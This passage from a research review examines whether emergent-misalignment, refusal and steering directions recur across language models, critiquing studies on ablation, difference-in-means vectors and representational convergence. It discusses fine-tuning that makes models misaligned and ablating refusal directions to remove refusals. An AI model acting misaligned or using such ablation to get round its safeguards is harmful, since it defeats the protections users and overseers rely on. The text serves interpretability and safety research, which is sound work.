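The raw cosine still matters for interventions, because steering and ablation act on the unwhitened activations. A direction can therefore work in a related model even if most of its overlap with that model's own direction comes from high-variance dimensions. Drake and Eberstadt copied a misalignment direction between two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B that share only their pretraining. The copied direction had a small but real effect, raising the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

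### The format of the training data

In all three advice datasets, a user asks for advice and the assistant answers in prose. Li and colleagues rewrote several datasets to separate this shared format from the content. One contains unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are harmless but can still cause emergent misalignment. In the original version, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function called `preferred_music_style()`, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence.

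This format change weakened emergent misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. They then compared misalignment directions within Olmo 3.1 32B and within Qwen 2.5 32B.

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
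| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In Qwen, the format of the fine-tuning data seems to affect the misalignment direction more than the subject does. The directions from conversational datasets about medical advice and musical taste have a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the subjects have little in common. When the medical data is rewritten as code with the same content, the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

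Part of this difference could come from the replies used to compute the directions. Models fine-tuned on code often answer ordinary questions with code. If most of those replies count as aligned, subtracting them from misaligned prose gives a vector that partly separates prose from code. Computing every direction from prose replies alone would test this explanation.

Li and colleagues also tested the directions by ablation. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

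The increase is hard to explain. The insecure-code direction has a cosine of −0.04 with the medical direction, so it accounts for only about 0.2% of that vector's squared length, and removing it should have left the medical direction almost unchanged. The insecure-code direction might have somehow limited misaligned answers in the medical model, or the ablation might have disturbed the model in some other way. Li and colleagues compared only these three conditions and didn't try ablating a random direction, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

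The result shows that the insecure-code direction can't replace the medical one. Drake and Eberstadt found the same in Qwen 2.5 32B. Ablating the medical model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Ablating a random direction as a control left the rate near 22%, and ablating the insecure-code direction did not remove the behavior either.

Datasets and models can also differ in the kind of misbehavior they produce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixtures of these behaviors, so similar rates are not evidence that the models share a misalignment direction.

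### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, in which fine-tuning has the strongest effect on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran them through each model before harmful fine-tuning and computed

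distance = 1 − cosine(activation on the prompt, average activation on the training prompts)

After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored each model's answers for evil. The prompts were sorted by their distance from the training data into groups of up to 20, and the groups' average scores were compared. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so answers to prompts further from the training data were generally less evil. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was only −0.07.

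The pattern is strong and appears in Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models. However, averaging over groups removes much of the noise, so the correlation for individual prompts would be weaker. Li and colleagues also chose the layer with the best correlation for each model, although they found similar results across many layers. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, distance is also confounded with how open-ended a prompt is, because open-ended prompts tend to lie closer to the training data.

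They use the same measure to argue that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75, compared with −0.08 when they instead told the original models to be evil. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models, and the contrast with fine-tuning does not hold in all of them. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 under the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma it was +0.69 under the instruction.

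Distance alone doesn't rule out a shared direction, either. Suppose fine-tuning changes each activation by

x′ = x + g(distance) u

where u is the same for every dataset and g shrinks as distance grows. Every fine-tune would then use one direction, but would use it most strongly on prompts like its own training data. The correlations would look much as Li and colleagues found them. Their case against a single direction rests on the cosines and the ablation, and the distance results mainly suggest why it matters what the data looks like.

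Distance also does not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to eight test questions and found that this could change the average evil score by 50 points or more. In the three models they examined, the correlation between distance and these changes was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to predict evil scores on the 822 prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

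### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the structure behind emergent misalignment in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf kept the text of the replies fixed, whereas persona vectors are usually computed from replies with different text. The model first answered a question under a neutral instruction. It then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance and once after one describing a cautious and helpful writer. Because the answer is identical both times, its wording can't cause the difference in activations.

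Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers, which gives 288 difference vectors per domain. The four directions that best summarize these vectors span a four-dimensional subspace. Nadaf compared two such subspaces by

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + cos² θ₃ + cos² θ₄) / 4

where the θ's are the principal angles between them, found by matching the closest pair of directions first, then the next closest at right angles to it, and so on. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and random ones average 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, and even the least similar pair, medicine and code, had 0.479.

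The overlap of 0.513 is 657 times chance, but random subspaces are a weak baseline. Nadaf repeated the procedure with instructions that changed only the writing style or the topic. The style subspaces had an overlap of 0.801 across domains, and the topic subspaces had an overlap of 0.455. Much of the 0.513 could therefore come from putting similar instructions before different questions.

Nadaf argues that style overlaps more because a formal tone looks much the same in any domain. The persona subspace is mostly distinct from the style subspace. With the domains combined into one eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast, the overlap was only 0.182 between persona and style, and 0.097 between persona and topic.

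The interventions are more convincing than the overlaps. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the subspace from its activations at three layers. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Adding the subspace to the original model raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

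The prevention result is harder to interpret because the model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained on, with its score on that task falling from 0.902 to zero. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from generalizing the advice beyond that task, or from learning it at all. Nadaf acknowledges this and adds that the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character of any kind.

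The subspace is also less important after fine-tuning. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

Pushing a model away from its misalignment direction does not always reduce misalignment. In a related experiment, Drake and Eberstadt did this to a 7B Qwen model while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. Random pushes left the rate at or below 24%. They suggest that the training compensated for the push by strengthening the direction. Nadaf's method only removes the component along the subspace, so there is no push for training to compensate for.

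Nadaf also compared the three models that Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters, which are small sets of untrained weight changes. Some of that similarity may arise because all three models learned to write short, confident advice, which the random adapters did not. Models fine-tuned on good advice in the same three domains would be a stricter control.

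Nadaf lists several other limits. All the results come from one model, one size and one fine-tuning method. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace could come from either pretraining or assistant training. The subspace also overlaps considerably with Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis (mean cosine 0.565), though removing only the part perpendicular to that axis still prevented misalignment.

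### Do the two findings conflict?

Li and colleagues and Nadaf disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues conclude that a single misalignment direction may not exist across all datasets. Nadaf, whose study includes code among its domains, concludes that harmful fine-tunes all draw on one structure.

The two studies agree on harmful advice. Nadaf's 0.90 comes only from medical, financial and sports fine-tunes, and Li and colleagues also found a high cosine between medical and financial advice. Nadaf's figure for code comes from describing a reckless writer to a model that had not been fine-tuned. It shows that the model represents recklessness similarly in coding and medical conversations, but not that fine-tuning on insecure code uses that representation.

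Nadaf fine-tuned models on insecure code, but this produced little misalignment at this model size. The models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, less often than models fine-tuned on the same code with an educational framing (4.5% to 8.0%). This was too little to test whether removing the subspace would prevent misalignment.

Nadaf measured how the first training step on each dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code would raise this preference slightly more than the educational version, but harmless chat data would raise it more than insecure code. These results give little evidence that code and advice cause misalignment through the same mechanism.

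Subspace overlap and cosine similarity also measure different things. Suppose p and q are perpendicular directions in a shared subspace, and medical training pushes the model along p while code training pushes it along q. The subspace is the same in both cases, so its overlap is 1, but the cosine between the two directions is 0. A four-dimensional subspace can contain up to four mutually perpendicular directions, so both studies could be right. Drake and Eberstadt's picture of several directions in a partly shared subspace would fit both results, although their whitened cosines suggest that the shared part is modest.

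Different fine-tuning methods further complicate the comparison. Nadaf used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, while Li and colleagues updated all the weights (full fine-tuning) when they trained Olmo on insecure code. In Qwen 2.5 32B, Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code caused misalignment only with LoRA, which produced 3.4% misaligned answers and moved the activations toward the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning produced 0.3% and moved the activations slightly away from that direction. If Olmo behaves similarly, some of the gap between its code and medical directions could come from the training method. Full fine-tuning on insecure code can still cause misalignment in other models, though, as other researchers found with GPT-4o.

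### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would apply both methods to the same models. Qwen 2.5 32B is a good candidate, because Drake and Eberstadt got misaligned answers from it 10.4% of the time after fine-tuning it on insecure code with the smallest version of LoRA. Researchers could first extract Nadaf's subspace from the original model, then fine-tune copies on medical advice and insecure code, each in conversational and code format, with the same training method and several random seeds.

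For each fine-tuned model, they would compute the misalignment direction v from prose replies, scale it to length 1, and measure how much of it lies in the subspace:

share = ‖Uᵀv‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The share is 1 if v lies entirely in that subspace, and about 0.0008 for a random direction in a model of width 5,120.

If all the directions lie mostly within the subspace and point in similar directions there, the convergence claim is right and format matters less than Li and colleagues think. If they lie mostly within the subspace but point in different directions there, both studies are right. If the code directions lie mostly outside the subspace, Nadaf's structure is specific to harmful advice rather than general to emergent misalignment.

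The researchers should also repeat each fine-tune while removing the subspace, because a direction could lie partly inside it for reasons unrelated to behavior. If Nadaf is right, this should prevent misalignment from insecure code as well as from advice. The control should be a random subspace that accounts for as much of the activations as the real one. Nadaf did not ensure this. The researchers should then check whether the model can still play a reckless character when asked, because otherwise a successful result would be ambiguous in the same way as Nadaf's.

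### Tests across base models

Li and colleagues found that conversational datasets give similar directions and code datasets give different ones in both Olmo and Qwen, which come from different developers. But they did not measure the same pairs of datasets in both models, so we can't check whether the cosine similarities rank in the same order.

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's average on 115 prompts, then used linear maps to transfer the resulting direction to the other models.

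He measured how many of the 115 replies contained code or references to insecure programming. The table gives the reduction from subtracting each vector for the six of twelve transfers that had a substantial effect. A vector failed a control if the control achieved at least half of the vector's reduction.

| Carried from → to | Native vector | Carried vector | Controls failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 38 | 43 | Random, wrong source or layer |
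| Qwen → Llama | 51 | 46 | All three |
| Gemma → Llama | 51 | 23 | All three |
| Qwen → Ministral | 38 | 25 | Random, perpendicular |
| Gemma → Ministral | 38 | 20 | All three |
| Ministral → Llama | 51 | 13 | All three |

The native vectors in Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed every control, but all six carried vectors failed the random-vector control. Syed concludes that the carried vectors affect behavior without targeting misalignment specifically. Vector length may explain the difference. Random vectors as long as the native ones barely affected these three models, so the carried vectors were probably longer, and any vector of that length might have had a similar effect.

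The experiment is a poor test of emergent misalignment because a reply can contain unwanted code without being harmful. Syed also steered only at the last token of the prompt and in the last layer, where no later layer processes the change, so steering can directly alter little more than the first token of the reply. Preventing a reply from opening with code could be enough to reduce the count.

Another weakness is that Syed fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts he used to compute and test the directions, and the models have far more than 115 dimensions. The failed controls therefore don't show that misalignment directions can't transfer.

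Syed also cites a 2026 study in which Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred sycophancy vectors between Llama and Qwen using a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features for two models. According to Syed, they didn't compare the transferred vectors with random or perpendicular ones, a test that his own transferred vectors failed.

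## Whether the methods would find a direction anyway

Difference-in-means returns exactly one vector for any two sets of requests, whether they are split into harmful and harmless or split at random. Obtaining a refusal vector from each of thirteen models is therefore no evidence that the models have anything in common, or even that any one of them has a refusal direction. Evidence for either claim has to come from how the vectors affect the models' behavior.

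Successful steering is also easier to achieve than it seems. If a model's later layers respond roughly linearly to its activations, the difference-in-means vector will steer the model almost automatically, and so will many other vectors. Successful steering in many models therefore shows mainly that they are all roughly linear in this sense. We would need other evidence to show that they have learned the same thing, and there are still several possible explanations for why they might have.

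### Vectors from meaningless labels

Suppose a researcher has 256 activations with 4,096 entries each, all pure noise with variance 1, and labels a random half of them "harmful". Subtracting the average of the other half from the "harmful" average gives a vector r that separates the two groups almost perfectly, because each activation x contributes 1/128 of its own group's average. This raises the score r · x of every "harmful" activation by about 4,096/128 = 32 and lowers every other score by the same amount. The other activations add noise with a standard deviation of about √(2 × 4,096/128) = 8. The groups' average scores therefore differ by about 64, or eight standard deviations, but this gap disappears on new activations that weren't used to compute r.

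Real activations vary mainly along far fewer dimensions, so the illusion is weaker in practice. But Arditi and colleagues used only 128 prompts of each kind, so a vector's score on its own training prompts is very weak evidence.

Even success on new prompts doesn't show that a model has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe trained on its activations distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance, even on reviews that weren't used to train the probe. A random network's activations still contain some information about the input words, which the probe can use.

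The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a copy of the network with randomized weights. For steering, a partly trained checkpoint is a more useful comparison, because a randomized network has no behavior to steer.

### What steering and ablation add

Let s be a score for some behavior, such as the log-odds of refusing, and suppose that the later layers compute it from the activation x in a roughly linear way:

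s(x) ≈ g · x + c

Here g is the gradient of the score, which gives the effect of a small change in each entry of x. Averaging over harmful requests, averaging over harmless ones and subtracting gives

g · r ≈ average s on harmful requests − average s on harmless requests

The left side is also the change in score when we add r to an activation. Adding r to a harmless request's activation must therefore raise its score by the full gap between the two classes, whatever r represents.

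Ablating r comes with a similar guarantee. It removes the whole difference between the class averages at that layer, so a linear score can no longer tell the classes apart on average. (The model might then refuse both kinds of request instead of answering both.)

Nothing guarantees this linearity, though. For the methods to succeed, one constant vector has to work on new prompts and over a distance as long as r, and the model must not recover the ablated information from other tokens or layers. Networks needn't behave this way, and the two small models with no usable direction for giving in to pushback apparently don't for that behavior. The thirteen refusal vectors are therefore evidence that refusal depends roughly linearly on activations in all thirteen models. They are much weaker evidence about what the vectors represent, because the algebra is the same whether r tracks danger, refusal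 or the opening of an apology.

Matched random controls rule out the possibility that any push of the same size would have the same effect. For a fair comparison, the controls must go through the same selection as the direction being tested. Arditi and colleagues chose Llama 3 8B's vector from 160 candidates. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyzes the same problem in studies that compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The best of M scores rises with M even if there is no real effect, by up to a constant times √(log M). With 160 independent, normally distributed scores, the best would on average be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen vector on new requests, which removes this bias from its reported success rate. But a random control gets the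 same advantage only if the researcher also draws 160 random directions and keeps the best.

Ablating a random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes almost nothing and the behavior is bound to survive. Ablating a vector from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal requests, would be a harder test if the activations vary as much along it as along the direction being studied.

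### Vectors that later layers cannot tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector is never the only one that works. Their derivation uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that lists how much each token's output score (its logit) changes with each entry of the activation. For a small enough push,

logits(x + αv) ≈ logits(x) + αJv

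Now take a vector w that the later layers ignore, so that Jw = 0. Adding it to v gives

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

The vectors v and v + w have the same effect on the output to first order, and the error in this approximation grows with α². The same holds for v plus any multiple of w, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well to first order.

A real model may not have such ignored directions. J has one row for each of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the few thousand entries of the activation, so it could in principle respond to every direction. The same w must also be ignored on every prompt, even though J changes with x.

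Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that later layers ignore about 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 86% to 88% in Qwen 2.5 3B. But they measured which dimensions activations vary along over 200 prompts, not which ones later layers respond to. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so this method would count at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as ignored, whatever later layers respond to. The reported 94% is below that minimum, and their own formula gives 98.6%.

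However, the conclusion doesn't depend on ignored directions. Researchers usually judge a steering vector by a single score, and the push changes that score by α(g · v). All vectors with the same g · v have the same effect on the score, which leaves 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions free. The extra part w can change the output a great deal, as long as it doesn't change the score.

### The orthogonal-perturbation test

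Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in both models. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector, v, from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered the models with v alone and with the sum of v and a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the replies to 100 new prompts for the trait. The researchers compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated the effects as equivalent if d was below 0.2.

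Over ten random vectors, the average size of d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and it was below 0.2 for every trait. With 100 independent replies in each condition, chance alone would give about 0.11, so there is little sign of any difference. In a larger run with 50 random vectors, three of the ten model-trait combinations exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29.

They also compared v with a vector from a different method, the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet every d was below 0.27. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but d was only 0.19.

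### Did the original vectors steer?

If v barely changes a model's replies, almost any replacement will look equivalent to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behavior, but they only plot v's own effect on the trait scores and don't report a d for it to compare with the 0.12.

The comparison of methods suggests that neither vector moved the trait scores much. A principal component has no natural sign, and the description of the method gives no rule for choosing one. If the component raised a trait score substantially, its negative would lower the score by about as much, and only one of the two could match v. The chance of getting the sign right by luck in all ten combinations is 1 in 1,024, so weak effects are a simpler explanation.

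Another problem is that the random vectors added to v had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 5, the sum would have a cosine of 0.98 with v, so the two would hardly count as different directions.

Another test avoids this problem by giving the added vector w the same length as v. It measures the distance between the next-token logits under different conditions.

| Model and trait | No steering → v | v → v + w | v → random vector | Pythagorean prediction for the random vector |
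|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 | 107.3 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |
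| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

Vectors at right angles to v disturb the model no less than random vectors do. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the opposite view because the second column is always smaller than the third. But replacing v with a random vector both removes v and adds something new. If those two changes are perpendicular, the total change should be the square root of the sum of their squares. The last column shows this value, calculated from the first two columns, and it is within 15% of the measured value every time.

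Vectors like w also affect the later layers. Adding w changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering with v did. In Qwen, v changed the logits hardly more than an arbitrary vector of the same length did.

Another result fits poorly with equivalence. When they compared v with the perturbed vector across types of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those that produced v. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally make d smaller, because it increases the standard deviation in d's denominator.

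These experiments add little to the algebra. Cases in which both vectors have been shown to steer the model are better evidence that the direction is not unique. For example, the sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred into Gemma worked even though their cosines with Gemma's own vector were near zero or negative.

### Consequences for cosines and ablation

Each steering vector has a part along g, which changes the score, and a remainder, which doesn't. If two vectors of equal length have the same part along g and unrelated remainders, their cosine equals the share of their squared length that lies along g. If that share is 10%, their cosine is only 0.1, even though they steer equally well. Nearly perpendicular sycophancy vectors could therefore still share a mechanism, and a high cosine can come from similar remainders, for example when the prompts have the same format.

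It is more informative to compare the vectors' effects on many different outputs, as Murphy and Brostow did with about 2,500 words. Each additional output that two vectors must affect in the same way reduces the ways they can differ.

Ablation is more selective than steering. Ablating a unit vector u changes a linear score by

−(u · x)(g · u)

so the result depends on how far the activation extends along u as well as on how the later layers respond to u. If u lies mostly at right angles to the direction that matters, a harder push can make up for that in steering, but nothing can make up for it in ablation. Two vectors that both pass an ablation test are therefore more likely to overlap than two that both pass a steering test.

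A model may use a direction even if ablating it doesn't change the model's behavior, because a second mechanism may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Linearity could explain why difference-in-means works within each model, but not why a rotation fitted on neutral text should make one model's truthfulness probe work in another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-known explanation for that kind of result. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality.

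A network can be described by the inner products between its activations for every pair of inputs. If two networks converged completely, so that these inner products were identical, some rotation would map one set of activations onto the other, and every direction within them would transfer. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the convergence hypothesis more loosely, as convergence "up to some transform", and how much this version predicts about directions depends on which transformations it allows.

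The evidence is less direct. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, found each image's nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model, and measured how many neighbors the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbors with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find the best solution.

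Gröger and colleagues recalculated the similarity between vision and language models after correcting for chance. When activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, some measures show similarity even between unrelated networks. They therefore shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once and ranges from 0 to 1, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure based on rotation, but stayed near 0.85 for one based on shared neighbors. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

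Even if two models place the same inputs near each other, a direction found in one may not work in the other. Bending a straight wire into a loose spiral leaves each point with the same nearest neighbors, but no single direction leads along the wire any more. However, Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models, and two language models may have much more in common.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give some support for that distinction in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They repeated the neighbor test with up to 15 million images and captions to search. With ten neighbors, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while the overlap between models of the same type stayed stable. In a small collection, both models can match a car to the same neighbor because there are few other cars. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in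 the same pose, while the language model finds one of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two types of model share broad categories but not finer structure. Harmful and harmless requests are broad categories, so even this coarse agreement might be enough for the distinction between them.

None of these measures shows what a network represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) connect this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Both dogs and a horse seen in poor light may cause the same brain state, so its causes alone don't settle whether it represents dogs. Landau and Keren argue that researchers must also look at how the rest of the system uses the state. Refusal vectors raise the same problem because they respond to both harm and the model's upcoming refusal.

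### Are untrained models more alike?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that 14 language models were less alike after training than before it. On 800 reasoning problems, the average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 with trained ones. The proportion of shared neighbors also fell, from 59.2% to 43.5%. They conclude that much of the similarity between trained models comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

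CKA varied widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In trained models, it was zero at the embeddings and 0.944 in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for directions. The middle-layer value is higher than the 0.864 for untrained models, so comparing only the middle layers might reverse the result.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared Qwen2 0.5B with FLAN-T5, an older model whose encoder reads text in both directions. CKA was about 0.81 without training and 0.01 with it, but shared neighbors rose with training, from 5–6% to 18–30%. He attributes the CKA result to a few very large activation entries in the trained models. That can't fully explain the results of Usama and Chang, who also found untrained models more similar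 than trained ones when they compared neighbors. But their problems came from four benchmarks with distinctive formats, and a random network could group problems by format simply because problems in the same format share words. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of individual concepts, which offer fewer such clues.

Usama and Chang found that CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's activations began to show whether its answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. If this holds for other behaviors, directions that describe the input should transfer better than those that shape the output, which would fit the gap Sadeghi and Becker found between probes and steering vectors. Usama and Chang also trained a probe in one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to others. The probe was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than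 always guessing the more common outcome. Ablating the corresponding subspace changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. So models can share information that a probe can read but that has little effect on their answers.

### Transferring a whole activation

In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit published a test of whether similar activations are interchangeable. He trained a small network to translate one model's activation for a question into another model's space. For three pairs of ordinary left-to-right transformers, the translated activation was closest to the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5, the translation did no better than chance.

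He then inserted the translated activation into the receiving model partway through its computation, after the prompt "Answer:". A trial succeeded if the text the model wrote was closer to the original question than to 19 others. From Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when he used the activation for a different question. With Mistral 7B as the receiver, none of the 60 trials succeeded. Even the successful outputs were only loosely related to the original question. For example, an activation for a question about bicycle wheels led Phi-3 to write about how many legs animals have.

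His title attributes the difference to architecture, but the evidence for that is weak because all three pairs in this last test were left-to-right transformers. Mistral is also larger than Phi-3 and, unlike Phi-3, was not trained to follow instructions. The 30 trials per pair used only ten questions. The experiment does show that a good match between activations doesn't guarantee an effect on behavior. It replaced a whole activation at one token, which is a harder test than adding a single direction throughout a reply.

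### Four explanations for recurrence

Models from different developers might yield similar directions because their training text, architectures or safety training are similar, or because researchers use similar prompts to find the directions. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results.

If the text is responsible, the directions should form during pretraining, before any safety training, and should appear in any architecture that learns the text well. The early evil vector in OLMo fits this. The models may not even need the same text. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated two artificial languages that share abstract rules, which stand for meaning, but have different vocabularies and low-level rules. Transformers each trained on only one of the languages still developed similar neighborhoods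 in their middle layers, because the best way to predict the next token in either language is to infer the abstract structure they share.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish this kind of similarity from alignment, in which two languages use the same directions. In a single model trained on both languages, alignment appeared only when enough of the training sentences mixed the two, so similar text alone is unlikely to make a copied vector work.

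If the architecture explains why these directions recur across models, they should be absent from models with a different architecture. Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 don't use attention but still have refusal directions, which counts against any explanation based on attention. Both networks do have a residual stream, however, and this might be why behaviors depend on directions. A vector added to the stream at one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If this explanation is right, the training text determines what models represent, and the architecture favors representing it linearly. Looking for the same directions in a network without a residual stream would test this.

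If safety training explains these directions, only models trained to refuse should have refusal directions, and traits nobody trains for should have none. Researchers have contradicted the second prediction by finding working vectors for humor in several models and for evil in base models. The first may be partly right. Given the results for base models and Codestral-Mamba, pretraining may supply a representation of harm that safety training then connects to refusing. In that case, models from developers with different policies should rank clearly harmful requests similarly along their refusal directions but rank borderline ones differently.

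The researchers' prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out because most studies use the same prompts for every model. If the prompts are responsible, two independent sets should produce different vectors in the same model, and the same set should produce similar vectors in different models. Joad and colleagues saw signs of the first effect in Gemma, where the choice of prompts greatly changed how many refusals an ablation removed.

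A crossed experiment could measure how much of the agreement between models comes from the prompts. Two teams would each write a set of harmful and harmless prompts, called P and Q, and compute a vector from each set in models A and B. They would then carry A's vector from P into B, using a map fitted on neutral text, and compare its effects on many different replies with those of B's own two vectors. If the carried vector behaves much more like B's vector from P than B's vector from Q, the prompts account for much of the agreement. If it resembles both equally, they probably don't. None of the studies discussed so far has done this.
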